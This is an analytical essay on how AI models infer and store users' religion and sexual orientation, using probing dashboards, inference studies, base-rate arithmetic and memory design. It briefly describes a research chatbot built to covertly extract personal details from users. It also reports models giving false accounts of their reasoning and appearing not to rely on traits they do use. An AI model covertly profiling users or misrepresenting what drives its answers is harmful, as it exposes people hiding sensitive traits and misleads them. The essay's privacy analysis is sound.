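An assistant that knows little about a woman who has secretly left her religion treats her as a believer. Supporters of adaptation would fix this stereotyping by giving the assistant more information about her, but the fact that sets her apart from her community is the one she is hiding. To treat her as an individual, the assistant would have to know her secret.

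### A picture the model cannot help forming

Supporters of adaptation reply that models infer things about users whether or not anyone wants them to. *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* offers a philosophical version of this reply, arguing that acquiring information is a change in someone's internal state rather than an action, so nobody can have a right that others not acquire it. People can have rights only against the means others use to get information and what they do with it. According to Mainz, even Rumbold and Wilson accept that a person who cannot avoid drawing a conclusion has no duty to avoid it.

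If this is right, "do not infer" makes sense as an instruction to developers, but little sense as one about what happens inside a model during a conversation. Developers act voluntarily when they build a memory feature, feed last month's question about God into tonight's conversation, or train a model to sort users by religion. In Mainz's story about the truck, Tim could avoid the inference by avoiding the evidence, but Mainz thinks it absurd to demand this of a neighbour. It is much less absurd to demand it of a company, which can decide not to collect the evidence.

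The other reply is that banning the assistant from acting on what it has inferred about the woman may only hide the inference from her. If its answers don't show what it has inferred, she has no reason to be careful with the assistant and no chance to correct a wrong guess. The guess may still affect the answers in ways she can't detect, such as by leading the assistant to leave out certain suggestions.

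To address hidden inferences, Wachter and Mittelstadt would require organisations to disclose what they intend to infer and how far they rely on stand-ins for sensitive traits. A general notice would put nobody at risk, but it wouldn't tell the woman what the assistant has concluded about her. A personal notice would tell her, but it would also put her secret in writing on the family laptop.

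## The case for asking users and showing them what was inferred

A personal notice would endanger the woman with the family laptop, but most users don't share her problem, and many would like to know what an assistant has concluded about them. A third group therefore wants assistants to tailor answers only to what users have said or approved, and to show users any other inferences so they can correct them. The assistant would ask the man buying a flat whether he wants to avoid paying interest. He could say yes and get useful advice without the assistant guessing his religion.

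Some evidence for adapting to faith supports asking users about it at least as well as it supports inferring it. Kadous and colleagues improved models' advice to believers by adding one line that stated the user's faith, and users can type that line themselves. For harder cases, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer a test in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*: "if a fully informed user would endorse a personalized behavior, it's likely legitimate". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) cites the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas's argument that showing users the model's picture of them is ethically necessary, because that picture may include protected traits they want to know about or change.

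### A panel beside the chat

Viégas helped build the best-known example of such a display, a prototype called TalkTuner, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They examined the internal state of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. They didn't rely on the chatbot's own explanations because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer.

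While this model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of 5,120 numbers, which change from layer to layer. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(\langle x, \theta \rangle)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Learning the weights requires conversations with users whose traits are known. Chen and colleagues couldn't find a suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user, for example, was an older adult or had little money. After the user's last message they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the model's internal state at the end of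 that sentence.

They trained a second set of probes to change the model's picture of the user. Each of these probes supplies a direction $v$, and the system adds a multiple of it to the model's internal numbers before the model answers:

$$x' = x + Nv$$

A larger $N$ means a stronger push. To test the method, Chen and colleagues took 30 questions for each trait, had the model answer each question twice with the trait pushed in opposite directions, and asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the two kinds of user.

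| Trait | Accuracy of the probes that read the trait | Success of the probes that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% |

Some of the changed answers were worse. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

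TalkTuner displays its best guess for each trait in a panel beside the chat, with a confidence percentage. Each guess starts as "unknown" and updates as the conversation goes on. If a guess is wrong, or if users want to see what happens, they can pin the trait to a value they choose, and the chatbot rewrites its answer.

Nineteen people tried the panel, most of them students or researchers with technical backgrounds. They asked for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chatbot for one task, a chatbot with the panel for another, and a chatbot with the panel and its controls for the third. After six turns of conversation, the panel was right about their age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time, well below its accuracy on invented users. Over all turns, it was right more often about men (70.4 per cent) than about women (58.6 per cent).

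Participants wanted to see what the model had inferred about them, rating this 6.11 out of 7, and rated the controls 6.00. One said they would "rather see it and be able to adjust it" than have it there but invisible. But five found it uncomfortable to see the guesses, and seven worried about privacy. Nearly half noticed biased answers, including a woman who got better answers after she set her gender to male.

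Religion and sexual orientation were not among the four traits. Chen and colleagues tried to include non-binary users, but dropped the category after finding, among other problems, that their data and probes mixed up non-binary identity with sexual orientation. A panel with that fault could show anyone looking at the screen a false claim about the user's sexuality.

### After TalkTuner

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) casts doubt on what the probes had measured. It reports predicting the same traits from short sequences of words and letters, without a language model, and being right 91 to 98 per cent of the time. The invented users' wording was enough to reveal their traits, so the probes' accuracy can't establish that Llama 2 Chat had inferred those traits, although it may have. Chen and colleagues provided better evidence when they changed the model's internal numbers and its answers changed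 too. They also noticed that when the panel was wrong about a participant, the chatbot's behaviour often matched the panel's error. For example, the chatbot was suggesting dresses to a man whom the panel labelled female.

A displayed guess may also reflect a default more than anything the user wrote. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the probing on four other open models. In the main model, a neutral message scored 94 per cent for male, and a user who called herself a mum of three still scored 50 per cent. A religion panel with a similar default might label almost everybody in a mostly Muslim town as Muslim. That would annoy a Christian there but suit the woman with the laptop.

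Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, trained a second model to answer questions about the internal state of the first and report what it assumes about a user, whether or not the assumption is true. They identify the assumption from answers that depend on the trait. For example, if the first model tells someone who wants to renew a driving licence to visit an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the person lives in Japan. In real conversations, the second model's reports matched the gender the first model had assumed 73 per cent of the time, and the user's real gender 61 per cent of the time. The first figure matters more for a panel that shows users what was inferred, since they need to know what is shaping their answers. Choi and colleagues also tested religion, but with invented users whose self-descriptions other models had written from stereotypes, so we can learn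 little from those results about a real person who is hiding a loss of faith.

Few of these methods have reached ordinary users. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 tools for inspecting or changing the inside of AI models. Only three are meant for people without technical training. Of those, only TalkTuner shows users what the model has inferred about them; the other two show traits of the chatbot. Huang and colleagues propose a successor called Latent Mirror, which would let users see and suppress such inferences. For example, a user who wonders why the assistant keeps suggesting low-salt recipes and short walks could discover that it has inferred a chronic illness from a single mention of a symptom. Huang and colleagues warn that such profiles could also help companies target advertising.

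### What people made of their own profiles

A long chat history can suggest much more personal things than TalkTuner's four traits. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew such conclusions from ChatGPT histories, although it can't show what ChatGPT itself infers or stores. Their 18 participants, nine men and nine women aged 18 to 54, lived in the United States, and 15 of them used language models every day.

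The tool took up to four messages from each of up to 100 recent conversations per person. A small model, GPT-4.1 Mini, first extracted facts, for example that a user had asked for help with a sick note. A stronger model, GPT-5.1 Chat, then drew inferences that went beyond the facts, for example that she might feel pressure to work while ill. It scored each inference for confidence and sensitivity and linked it to the messages it came from. An average of 208 messages per person produced 411 inferences, about two per message. Participants picked one inference from each of six categories, including identity, relationships and goals, and the tool added the most sensitive one remaining in each category.

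Participants rated 77 per cent of the inferences as accurate, but in 23 cases they agreed with an inference and saw little value in the system knowing it. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't want it to remember anything about family or emotions. Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising. These got an average comfort rating of 1.74 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for intrusive inferences that were expected. Participants were most protective of inferences about their relationships and most relaxed about inferences about their interests.

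Participants' discomfort had two main sources, which need different controls. Twenty-two inferences were both wrong and uncomfortable, and people wanted to correct or withdraw inferences like these. In one case, the tool had treated a detail from a job advert the participant pasted into the chat as a fact about the participant. Another 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable. A correction button doesn't help with these, and participants wanted to restrict who could use them. The same problem is much more dangerous for an apostate whose profile records that she has left her religion.

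Participants also wanted some inferences to expire with the task that produced them, and wanted companies to ask before sharing any. Monteiro and colleagues propose letting users accept or reject each new inference, with the evidence in view, before the assistant uses it. With two inferences per message, reviewing them could become a lot of work. They acknowledge this, but point out that standing preferences, which take less effort, ignore the context of each request. People also seem to dislike interruptions. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), they would rather adjust an assistant's behaviour in a settings area than in the middle of a task.

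A profile can also expose people other than its owner. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), a participant objected to an inference about addiction recovery because it might reveal who in their life was in recovery. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants had profiles shaped by another person's messages on a shared account. On a family account, the woman's question about God could appear in what looks like her father's profile, and he might ask who wrote it.

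### Asking the woman who is fasting

Suppose a woman who keeps her lack of religion secret asks an assistant about headaches, and it responds by asking whether she is religious. If she types no, her secret is in the chat log. If she types yes, she has lied, and the assistant may treat her as a believer from then on. She could decline to answer, but people may draw conclusions from that too.

How much they can read into it depends on who else declines. Suppose that 5 per cent of users in her town have secretly left the faith, and that half of them would skip the question, while only 5 per cent of believers would. The chance that a person who skips it is an apostate is then

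$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.34$$

In this invented example, silence could raise a relative's suspicion from 5 per cent to about a third. If 45 per cent of believers also skipped the question, the suspicion would rise only to 5.5 per cent. Refusals stand out when an assistant makes everyone choose an answer, but not when the question is in an optional setting that most people never open.

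The assistant could also ask what the user needs without asking about identity. It might ask the woman whether she wants practical, medical or religious advice about fasting. Many believers would choose practical advice, so that choice reveals very little. Asking the man about interest reveals slightly more, since in many places most people who avoid interest are Muslims, but it still doesn't make him declare his religion.

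Asking doesn't stop a model from inferring. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) tested GPT-5, which is now several versions old, on career advice. When users asked for advice "as a man" or "as a woman", the model declined more than 98 per cent of the time and asked for more context, which is roughly what supporters of asking would want. But when the researchers put a favourite sport in its context as if it came from memory, GPT-5 recommended stereotypically male jobs in 82.7 per cent of cases for sports associated with men and 62.5 per cent for sports associated with women. A model's request for more context can therefore lead users to believe, wrongly, that it isn't already relying on inferences about them.

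Showing the inferences would reveal this, but the woman's brother could see them too. A panel like TalkTuner's, extended to religion, would display her disbelief beside every conversation, including those unrelated to religion. Changing the entry to "Muslim" might not be enough, because TalkTuner marks any trait that a user has set by hand, and her brother might wonder why she had changed it. A separate page behind a password would be safer, at least if her family didn't demand the password.

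Hiding the page from her too would stop her from deleting entries that her brother might still get by asking the assistant about her. The safest version of this proposal would let her look up the profile when she is alone and would never display it unprompted.

### Several framings for everyone

Another way to protect her is to give everybody who asks the same question the same answer. If an answer depends only on the question, someone who reads it learns nothing about the user beyond what the question revealed. For the fasting question, the assistant could start with advice about water, sleep and coffee, then add one line for people with a medical condition, one on religious exemptions, and one for people joining in for a day. Her brother would see only that she had asked about fasting. The man asking about mortgages would get a line about home finance without interest, and could ask for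 more.

This is close to a model that lays out every reasonable answer, which Sorensen and colleagues contrasted with a steerable one. The drawbacks are that answers get longer and somebody has to choose which framings to include. A developer might choose them by country, which would avoid guesses about individual users but could leave out small minorities. Users who ask for more about one framing also reveal an interest in it, though a nurse or a curious colleague might ask for the same thing.

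The method fails when the help a user needs would reveal the secret. The woman may want tips on appearing religiously observant, but it wouldn't make sense to add those to every answer about fasting. She has to ask for them, and the answer has to reflect what she said.

*Session-only preferences* are meant for cases like this. The assistant would use what she tells it until the conversation ends, then discard it without adding it to a profile. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted something similar, a temporary chat whose inferences the system would forget. But users would have to repeat themselves, and a participant in the TalkTuner study complained about having to type the same personal information "over and over again". People who don't mind a permanent record could choose to save a preference, as the man buying a flat might do with his wish to avoid interest. If the assistant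 saved nothing about religion unless users asked it to, an empty entry would be normal and would reveal little about the woman.

But she would have to know that the setting was on before she typed anything, and trust the company to delete what she wrote. She can also approve only the inferences that she thinks of or that the assistant shows her, and people are bad at predicting what a model can infer from their text. The setting wouldn't protect the conversation while it was open on the screen. If her family are used to seeing a full chat history on the laptop, she may have to explain why an evening's conversation is missing.

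## How accurately models infer religion and sexuality from writing

How often guesses about someone's religion or sexuality are right partly determines whether an assistant should act on them, show them to the person, or avoid making them. Researchers have good evidence that language models can infer a person's sex, age or home city from ordinary writing. The evidence for religion and sexual orientation is much weaker, and it comes from people who had already told somebody their religion or orientation.

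### Why a program that predicts words learns about writers

Developers start by training a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of texts. Nobody tells the model who wrote them, but facts about the writers help it predict their words. For example, someone who spells "colour" with a "u" is more likely to write "lift" than "elevator". A model that responds to the spelling will predict the later word better, and training strengthens whatever improves its predictions.

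An ideal predictor would average over every kind of person who could have written the text so far:

$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{next word} \mid k, \text{text})$$

Here $k$ is a kind of writer, such as a British or an American one, and $P(k \mid \text{text})$ is a guess about the writer that each new word updates. A real model needn't calculate this sum, but it has to use the same clues to predict as well.

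*Language Models Model Us*, a post from the research training programme MATS, makes a similar argument. It reports that an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to act as an assistant, identified a prolific blogger with 92 per cent confidence from a 300-word comment he had written. The model had probably been trained on a great deal of his writing. Most people have published far less, so a model can usually infer things about them only from their resemblance to other writers.

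How much a model can infer from writing depends on the trait. Someone's country affects the spelling, prices and place names in almost everything they write, but their religion may have no effect on a question about a spreadsheet. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately models infer each trait, because the theory only explains why they infer traits.

Most of these experiments give a model some writing and ask it about the author. Conversation is somewhat different, because an assistant may infer more or less about its user than anyone asks it to report.

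### Eight traits on Reddit

The best-known experiment is in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They spent about 112 hours reading every profile and recording what they could tell about eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then asked nine language models for their three best guesses about each trait.

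GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that was right 85.5 per cent of the time and a correct answer among its three guesses 95.2 per cent of the time. The researchers estimate that models make these inferences at a hundredth of the cost of human readers. In one of their examples, a commenter mentioned getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

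Religion and sexual orientation were not among the eight traits, so the 85 per cent figure may not apply to them. Even among those eight, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 97.8 per cent for sex to 62.5 per cent for income.

The overall figure also comes from an easier task than it seems to. The Reddit users never confirmed their traits, so a guess counted as "correct" if it agreed with the researchers' own reading. If the researchers and GPT-4 both mistook a woman for a man, the guess was marked correct. The researchers also recorded a trait only when they could find evidence of it. Of the 4,160 possible answers (eight traits for each of 520 people), the main test used the 1,066 about which they felt at least "quite certain". GPT-4's 85 per cent accuracy therefore covers only the quarter or so of cases in which a careful reader could already infer the trait. If someone had hidden a trait successfully,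 the researchers would have had nothing to record, and the model's guess would not have counted.

Someone could also build a chatbot to draw personal details out of its users. Staab and colleagues built one that chatted pleasantly while secretly seeking the user's age, sex and location, and tested it on other chatbots playing the users. It identified 59.2 per cent of these details correctly, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them. Few ordinary assistants would have this aim.

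### What newer models do

In the Reddit experiment, larger models did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 was right 51 per cent of the time and the largest 66 per cent. The best models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, so they are probably at least as good at picking up clues. The Straits Times found that three current chatbots gave good descriptions of Marcus, the person it had invented.

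Models can sound sure of themselves and still be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of six leading models and an author who didn't fit the stereotype for their age. The models misjudged the author's age, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and explaining their answers did not lead them to correct the mistake.

The same paper describes an experiment in which Wyss and Overdorf (2025) had a program match social media posts to their authors. They found no measurable demographic bias when the true author was among the candidates. When they removed the true author, the program tended to pick somebody from the same demographic group. That tendency could matter a great deal for inferring religion. If a user has left the faith she grew up in and a model has to choose from a list of faiths, it may still pick that one.

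Inference doesn't require a powerful model, either. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments to predict traits such as personality type, country and gender, and they often beat a naive guess. How well they did depended on the trait and the forum. A person may therefore reveal much more in one conversation than in another, even when writing just as carefully.

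### Sexual orientation in dating profiles

*Language Models Model Us* directly tested whether GPT-3.5 could infer sexual orientation from writing. It used essays that members of the dating site OkCupid wrote about themselves in 2012, along with the traits they had declared to the site. The model was given an average of 300 words by each person and chose a label for each trait. Most runs covered 300 people. The post compares the results with a baseline, which for accuracy is the score from giving everyone the most common label.

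| Trait | Most common label for everyone | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Education | 56% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

The model beat the baseline for the first four traits, but for sexual orientation it did much worse than a program that always answers "straight" without reading the essays.

The 93 per cent is probably wrong, though. The post also gives a Brier score for each trait, which measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth:

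$$B = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability given to label $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). If 93 per cent of the members were straight, a program that gave everyone probabilities matching the group's proportions would have an average score of about $1 - 0.93^2$, or roughly 0.13, compared with the 0.29 reported in the post.

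According to a footnote, the baseline comes from a Gallup survey of the population, in which 92.4 per cent of people were straight, and not from the OkCupid members, which may explain this. A score of 0.29 would fit a sample in which about 84 per cent were straight. This is plausible, since most of the example profiles in the post come from the San Francisco area. Always answering "straight" would then have been right about 84 per cent of the time, still well above GPT-3.5's accuracy.

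The model was wrong about 33 per cent of the members. If 16 per cent were gay or bisexual and it got all of them wrong, the remaining errors, 17 per cent of members, must have been straight people it labelled gay or bisexual. That is a fifth of all the straight members, and the share would be higher if the model got any of the gay and bisexual members right.

The essays may still contain some information about orientation. When the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities to match how often it was right, its Brier score improved from 0.42 to 0.18, although its accuracy rose only to 70 per cent. A better model might infer orientation more accurately from the same text. In a later comment on the post, its author calls GPT-3.5 "absolutely ancient" and expects current models to do much better, although this is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result.

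Dating profiles should also make the task easier than most writing. People on a dating site want suitable partners to find them, and the researchers removed profiles that revealed the writer's gender but not those that revealed orientation. A question to an assistant about a spreadsheet or a headache would usually contain much less evidence.

### Religion on Facebook and Twitter

Researchers predicted religion from text before chat assistants existed. *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (Cutler and Kulis, 2018) used posts by people who had taken a personality quiz and agreed to share their data. The method ignored word order. It counted how often each person used each word, gave more weight to words fewer people used, and learned which words went with which label. It was trained on 80 per cent of the people and tested on the rest.

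It predicted gender with 90.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.8 per cent for always choosing the larger group. For religion, with 8,388 people in five groups, it scored 54.1 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for always choosing the largest group. So using at least 500 words of someone's Facebook posts, and often far more, improved the guess about their religion by about five percentage points.

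The method is crude by current standards, and a language model that uses the meaning of whole sentences would probably do better. But the categories are unusually relevant because they include atheists, agnostics and people who answered "none". They leave out Muslims and Jews, since Cutler and Kulis kept only the most common answers. Cutler and Kulis found that many of the words their program used to tell atheists from agnostics were related to gender. Its predictions about religion differed more between men and women than people's real answers did. The program was partly inferring a writer's gender and then applying a generalisation about what men or women believe.

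*U.S. Religious Landscape on Twitter* (Chen, Weber and Okulicz-Kozaryn, 2014) compares about 225,000 Twitter users in the United States who mentioned a religion or atheism in their public profiles with about 25,000 who mentioned neither. The first group included 202,563 Christians, 7,765 atheists, 6,040 Muslims and 204 Hindus.

Some of the labels based on these declarations were wrong. One person labelled Hindu, for example, had worked for the newspaper *The Hindu*. The researchers checked samples of 200 people from each group and judged 91 per cent of the labels correct on average. For Jews the figure was only 78 per cent, mostly because some profiles labelled Jewish expressed hostility to Jews.

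They then built programs to identify members of each group among the other users. The accounts a person followed predicted their group more reliably than the words in their tweets did. Users were also hundreds of times more likely to follow someone who shared their religion than someone who didn't. Religion may therefore be easier to infer from whom people associate with than from how they write, and a chat assistant normally has only the writing.

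### Religion in ChatGPT histories

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is the most relevant study of religion because it uses real conversations with an assistant. The researchers recruited people through a website for paid online tasks. Participants donated their full ChatGPT histories and answered a survey about themselves. An automatic filter excluded anyone who had explicitly stated their identity, such as by writing "I am Christian". For religion, the researchers used 212 participants in India who also donated their Google and YouTube histories. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, read each kind of history and labelled the person Hindu, Muslim, Christian or other.

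Zaman and Garimella report the results as *weighted F1*. For each label, this combines precision (the share of people given the label who really belong to it) with recall (the share of people who belong to it whom the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Each overall score is an average of the labels' scores that gives more weight to larger groups, and a perfect score is 1. In the revised version of the paper, the scores for religion were 0.71 from ChatGPT conversations, 0.75 from Google searches, 0.83 from YouTube searches and 0.72 from videos watched.

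The high score for YouTube searches rests largely on people searching directly for devotional material, which is a much more obvious sign of religion than writing style. The filter also removed statements of identity only from the ChatGPT conversations. With just 212 people, the four-point gap between ChatGPT and Google could be due to chance.

The score of 0.71 may not mean that the model learned anything about religion from the conversations. Zaman and Garimella don't report how many of the 212 were Hindu. Suppose 80 per cent were, which is about the share in India as a whole, and a program labels everyone Hindu. Its precision for that label is 0.8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is about 0.89. It scores zero for the other labels because it never uses them. The weighted average is

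$$0.8 \times \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 1}{0.8 + 1} \approx 0.71$$

This is exactly what the model scored after reading people's ChatGPT histories. By the same calculation, this program would score 0.83 without reading anything if slightly more than 88 per cent of the sample were Hindu. The model may well have done better than the program on the people who weren't Hindu, but the published scores don't show whether it did.

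The paper's first version reported 0.79 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for YouTube searches, figures that readers may still come across. They came from a lenient procedure that allowed the model up to 20 guesses per person. The model guessed after reading the first 5 per cent of a history, again after 10 per cent, and so on, and the researchers stopped and recorded its answer as soon as it was right. Under that rule, a program that chose one of the four religious labels at random each time would eventually be right about more than 99 per cent of people.

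An average weighted by group size can also hide failures on small groups. In the first version, the model scored 0.84 overall for age, but it identified only 36 per cent of people aged 45 or over. For religion, the paper gives no separate results for Muslims, Christians or others.

The study had no suitable label for people who had left a religion. Survey respondents and the model chose from the same four options, so a former Muslim could call herself Muslim or pick "other", along with everyone else whose faith wasn't listed. The study can't show whether Llama 3.3 could have told her apart from a believer.

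Zaman and Garimella also looked at what people tell ChatGPT outright, using a larger collection of 1.24 million messages from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A classifier put 34.5 per cent of the messages into one of 20 categories of personal information. Of those, about 3 per cent (nearly 13,000 messages) were about religion and only 0.11 per cent (fewer than 500) were about sexual orientation, the rarest category. These numbers may be too high because the classifier assumed that people were asking about themselves, so a nurse's question about Ramadan could count as a disclosure of her religion.

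### Rare traits and false labels

Suppose a company uses a program to find which of 100,000 users have a trait that 1 per cent of them share. The program identifies 80 per cent of the people who have the trait (its *sensitivity*) and rules out 90 per cent of those who don't (its *specificity*). These rates are invented, but most people would call the program accurate.

Of the 1,000 people with the trait, it labels 800. Of the 99,000 without it, it wrongly labels 10 per cent, or 9,900. So of the 10,700 people with the label, only 7.5 per cent have the trait. Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value*, and it depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the trait:

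| Base rate | Correct labels | False labels | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 9,500 | 29.6% |
| 20% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 66.7% |

At a base rate of 1 per cent, the imaginary program would need a specificity of about 99.2 per cent for even half its labels to be right. On the dating profiles, GPT-3.5 mislabelled at least a fifth of the straight members, so its specificity was at most 80 per cent. With a specificity no higher than that, the program would produce at least 19,800 false labels.

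As with the dating profiles, accuracy is a misleading measure here. The program classifies 89.9 per cent of the 100,000 users correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99 per cent of them.

This doesn't make the label harmless when it is correct, because even a weak label tells an observer something. Its strength is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is if a person has a trait than if they do not. The program labels 80 per cent of people who have the trait and 10 per cent of those who don't, so the ratio is 8. An observer can multiply the odds he already had in mind by this number:

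$$\text{odds after the label} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

For a random user, the label raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, which is the 7.5 per cent given earlier. If the brother of the woman with the family laptop already thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she has stopped believing, the same label raises his estimate to 67 per cent.

Clues also add up. Three independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise the probability for a random user from 1 per cent to about 84 per cent. The true figure would be lower because clues from one person's writing are rarely independent. Someone who asks one question about God, for example, will often ask another for the same reason. But a long history of conversations clearly reveals more than a single message, so a model might infer more from a year of chats than from the 300-word essays.

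### What models assume before reading anything

When a model infers a user's religion or sexuality, its starting odds come from its training and may not match the population. If those odds are wrong, the model can weigh every clue correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

Stories written by language models give some idea of these assumptions. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined the religion of characters in generated stories about rituals in four Indian states. Hindus are the majority in all four, and their share of the characters was even larger than their share of the population. Asking for more diversity made little difference in Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. It helped in Odisha, but mostly by adding followers of tribal religions, with hardly any more Muslims.

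Inventing a character is a different task from guessing about a user, but if the same assumption affects both, a model would need unusually strong evidence to infer that a user in Uttar Pradesh is Muslim.

For sexual orientation, GPT-3.5 erred in the other direction on the dating profiles, labelling far too many straight people gay or bisexual. The wording of the task may partly explain this, since a model that has to choose between "straight", "bisexual" and "gay" may treat all three as serious possibilities, even though "straight" is far more common. If nobody asks an assistant about a user's orientation, it might assume that the user is straight.

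Assuming that everyone belongs to the majority gives members of minorities worse answers, but it also helps to hide apostates and closeted users. Overestimating how many users belong to a minority puts suspicion on people who don't. A developer can check for both errors by comparing the model's guesses with population figures. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method of this kind. It has models describe invented people and list their religion and sexual orientation, then compares the totals with real percentages.

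But matching the population on average wouldn't show that the model was right about individuals, because it could classify the correct proportion of people as straight and still be wrong about which people are.

### People who never declared the trait

Most people in these datasets had told somebody about the trait. The dating site's members declared their orientation to possible partners, the Twitter users put their religion in a public profile, and the Facebook users and the 212 Indians answered questions about it. Chen, Weber and Okulicz-Kozaryn warn that most believers may not mention their religion on Twitter, so their data may overrepresent people who are very religious or like to share such information.

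Models could be less accurate for people who hide a trait. A closeted man may have spent years learning to talk like the straight men around him and may avoid subjects that could raise questions. His writing might therefore contain few of the patterns a model learned from the writing of openly gay men.

Accuracy could also be higher on private chats than on public posts. People who can't talk to their families may confide in an assistant, or ask it questions they would never post in public. The woman with the family laptop would not have gone on Facebook to ask for arguments against the existence of God. We can't tell from results on public posts how much her private chats reveal.

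A model can score higher on standard tests by failing to detect people who have secretly left their religion. Suppose 1,000 people in a survey describe themselves as Muslim, and 30 of them have secretly stopped believing. A model that labels all 1,000 as Muslim matches every survey answer and gets a perfect score. If another model correctly detects 20 of the 30, the test counts those 20 as mistakes. A developer relying on this test would think the second model slightly less accurate, when it is much more dangerous to those 20 people.

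A "no religion" option wouldn't solve this, because people who hide their disbelief at home may also hide it from a survey. Some might answer honestly if the survey were anonymous, but they would also have to hand over their writing, which could identify them.

Researchers could instead ask people who have since come out, or openly left a religion, to donate what they wrote while they were still hiding it. This would give a much better idea of the risk, but it would miss people who never feel safe enough to speak, and they may write differently. The collection would also be useful to anyone training a program to find closeted people, so the researchers would need to guard it very carefully or not assemble it.

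For now, it is safer for a developer to assume that a model will sometimes recognise closeted users, and that neither the model nor the developer will be able to detect when it has. GPT-3.5's poor result on dating profiles and GPT-4's success on Reddit don't establish whether a model will recognise these users.

### When the guess is wrong

In the example with a base rate of 1 per cent, the program wrongly labels more than 12 people for every one it labels correctly. If the label is "apostate" or "gay", each wrongly labelled person could face the same dangers as someone who has the trait. Anyone who sees the label is unlikely to know how often such labels are wrong.

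Such mistakes affect some groups more than others. In the first version of Zaman and Garimella's study, the model never correctly identified the gender of 95 of the 359 women, even with up to 20 attempts at each, compared with only 9 of the 698 men. The misclassified women had mostly written about technical subjects, which the model often described as male-dominated when explaining its guesses. Zaman and Garimella point out that people who fit a stereotype quickly lose their privacy, while those who don't are treated as someone they aren't.

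Models would probably be most likely to mislabel the religion or sexuality of people who take an interest in beliefs or orientations they don't share. A devout student may read critics of her faith to answer them, and a mother may want to understand her gay son. They have no reason to be careful about what they type because they have nothing of their own to hide.

A false label is also hard to disprove, because nobody can produce a document showing that they believe in God or are straight. The student could at least point to her coursework, but the mother may be able to explain her questions only by telling people about her son.

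## What assistants with memory record about their users

A guess about someone's religion or sexuality, right or wrong, can do more harm once an assistant saves it. The best evidence about what assistants save comes from ChatGPT, but OpenAI has redesigned ChatGPT's memory since researchers collected the data.

### From one conversation to the next

When an assistant remembers something about a user, it writes text about the user, saves it outside the model, and gives it to the model to read in later conversations, without changing the model.

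Users can ask an assistant to remember a fact, but the model can usually also save whatever seems useful. ChatGPT may do this after any message, while Claude picks out memories at the end of a session, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models use what they remember. Some systems store separate entries, such as "User is vegetarian", and others keep a running summary. Deleting an entry is easier than removing one fact from a summary, because a single sentence in a summary can draw on a dozen conversations.

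In the simplest design, the assistant puts every memory in front of each new question:

$$\text{prompt} = m_1 \,\|\, m_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, m_n \,\|\, q$$

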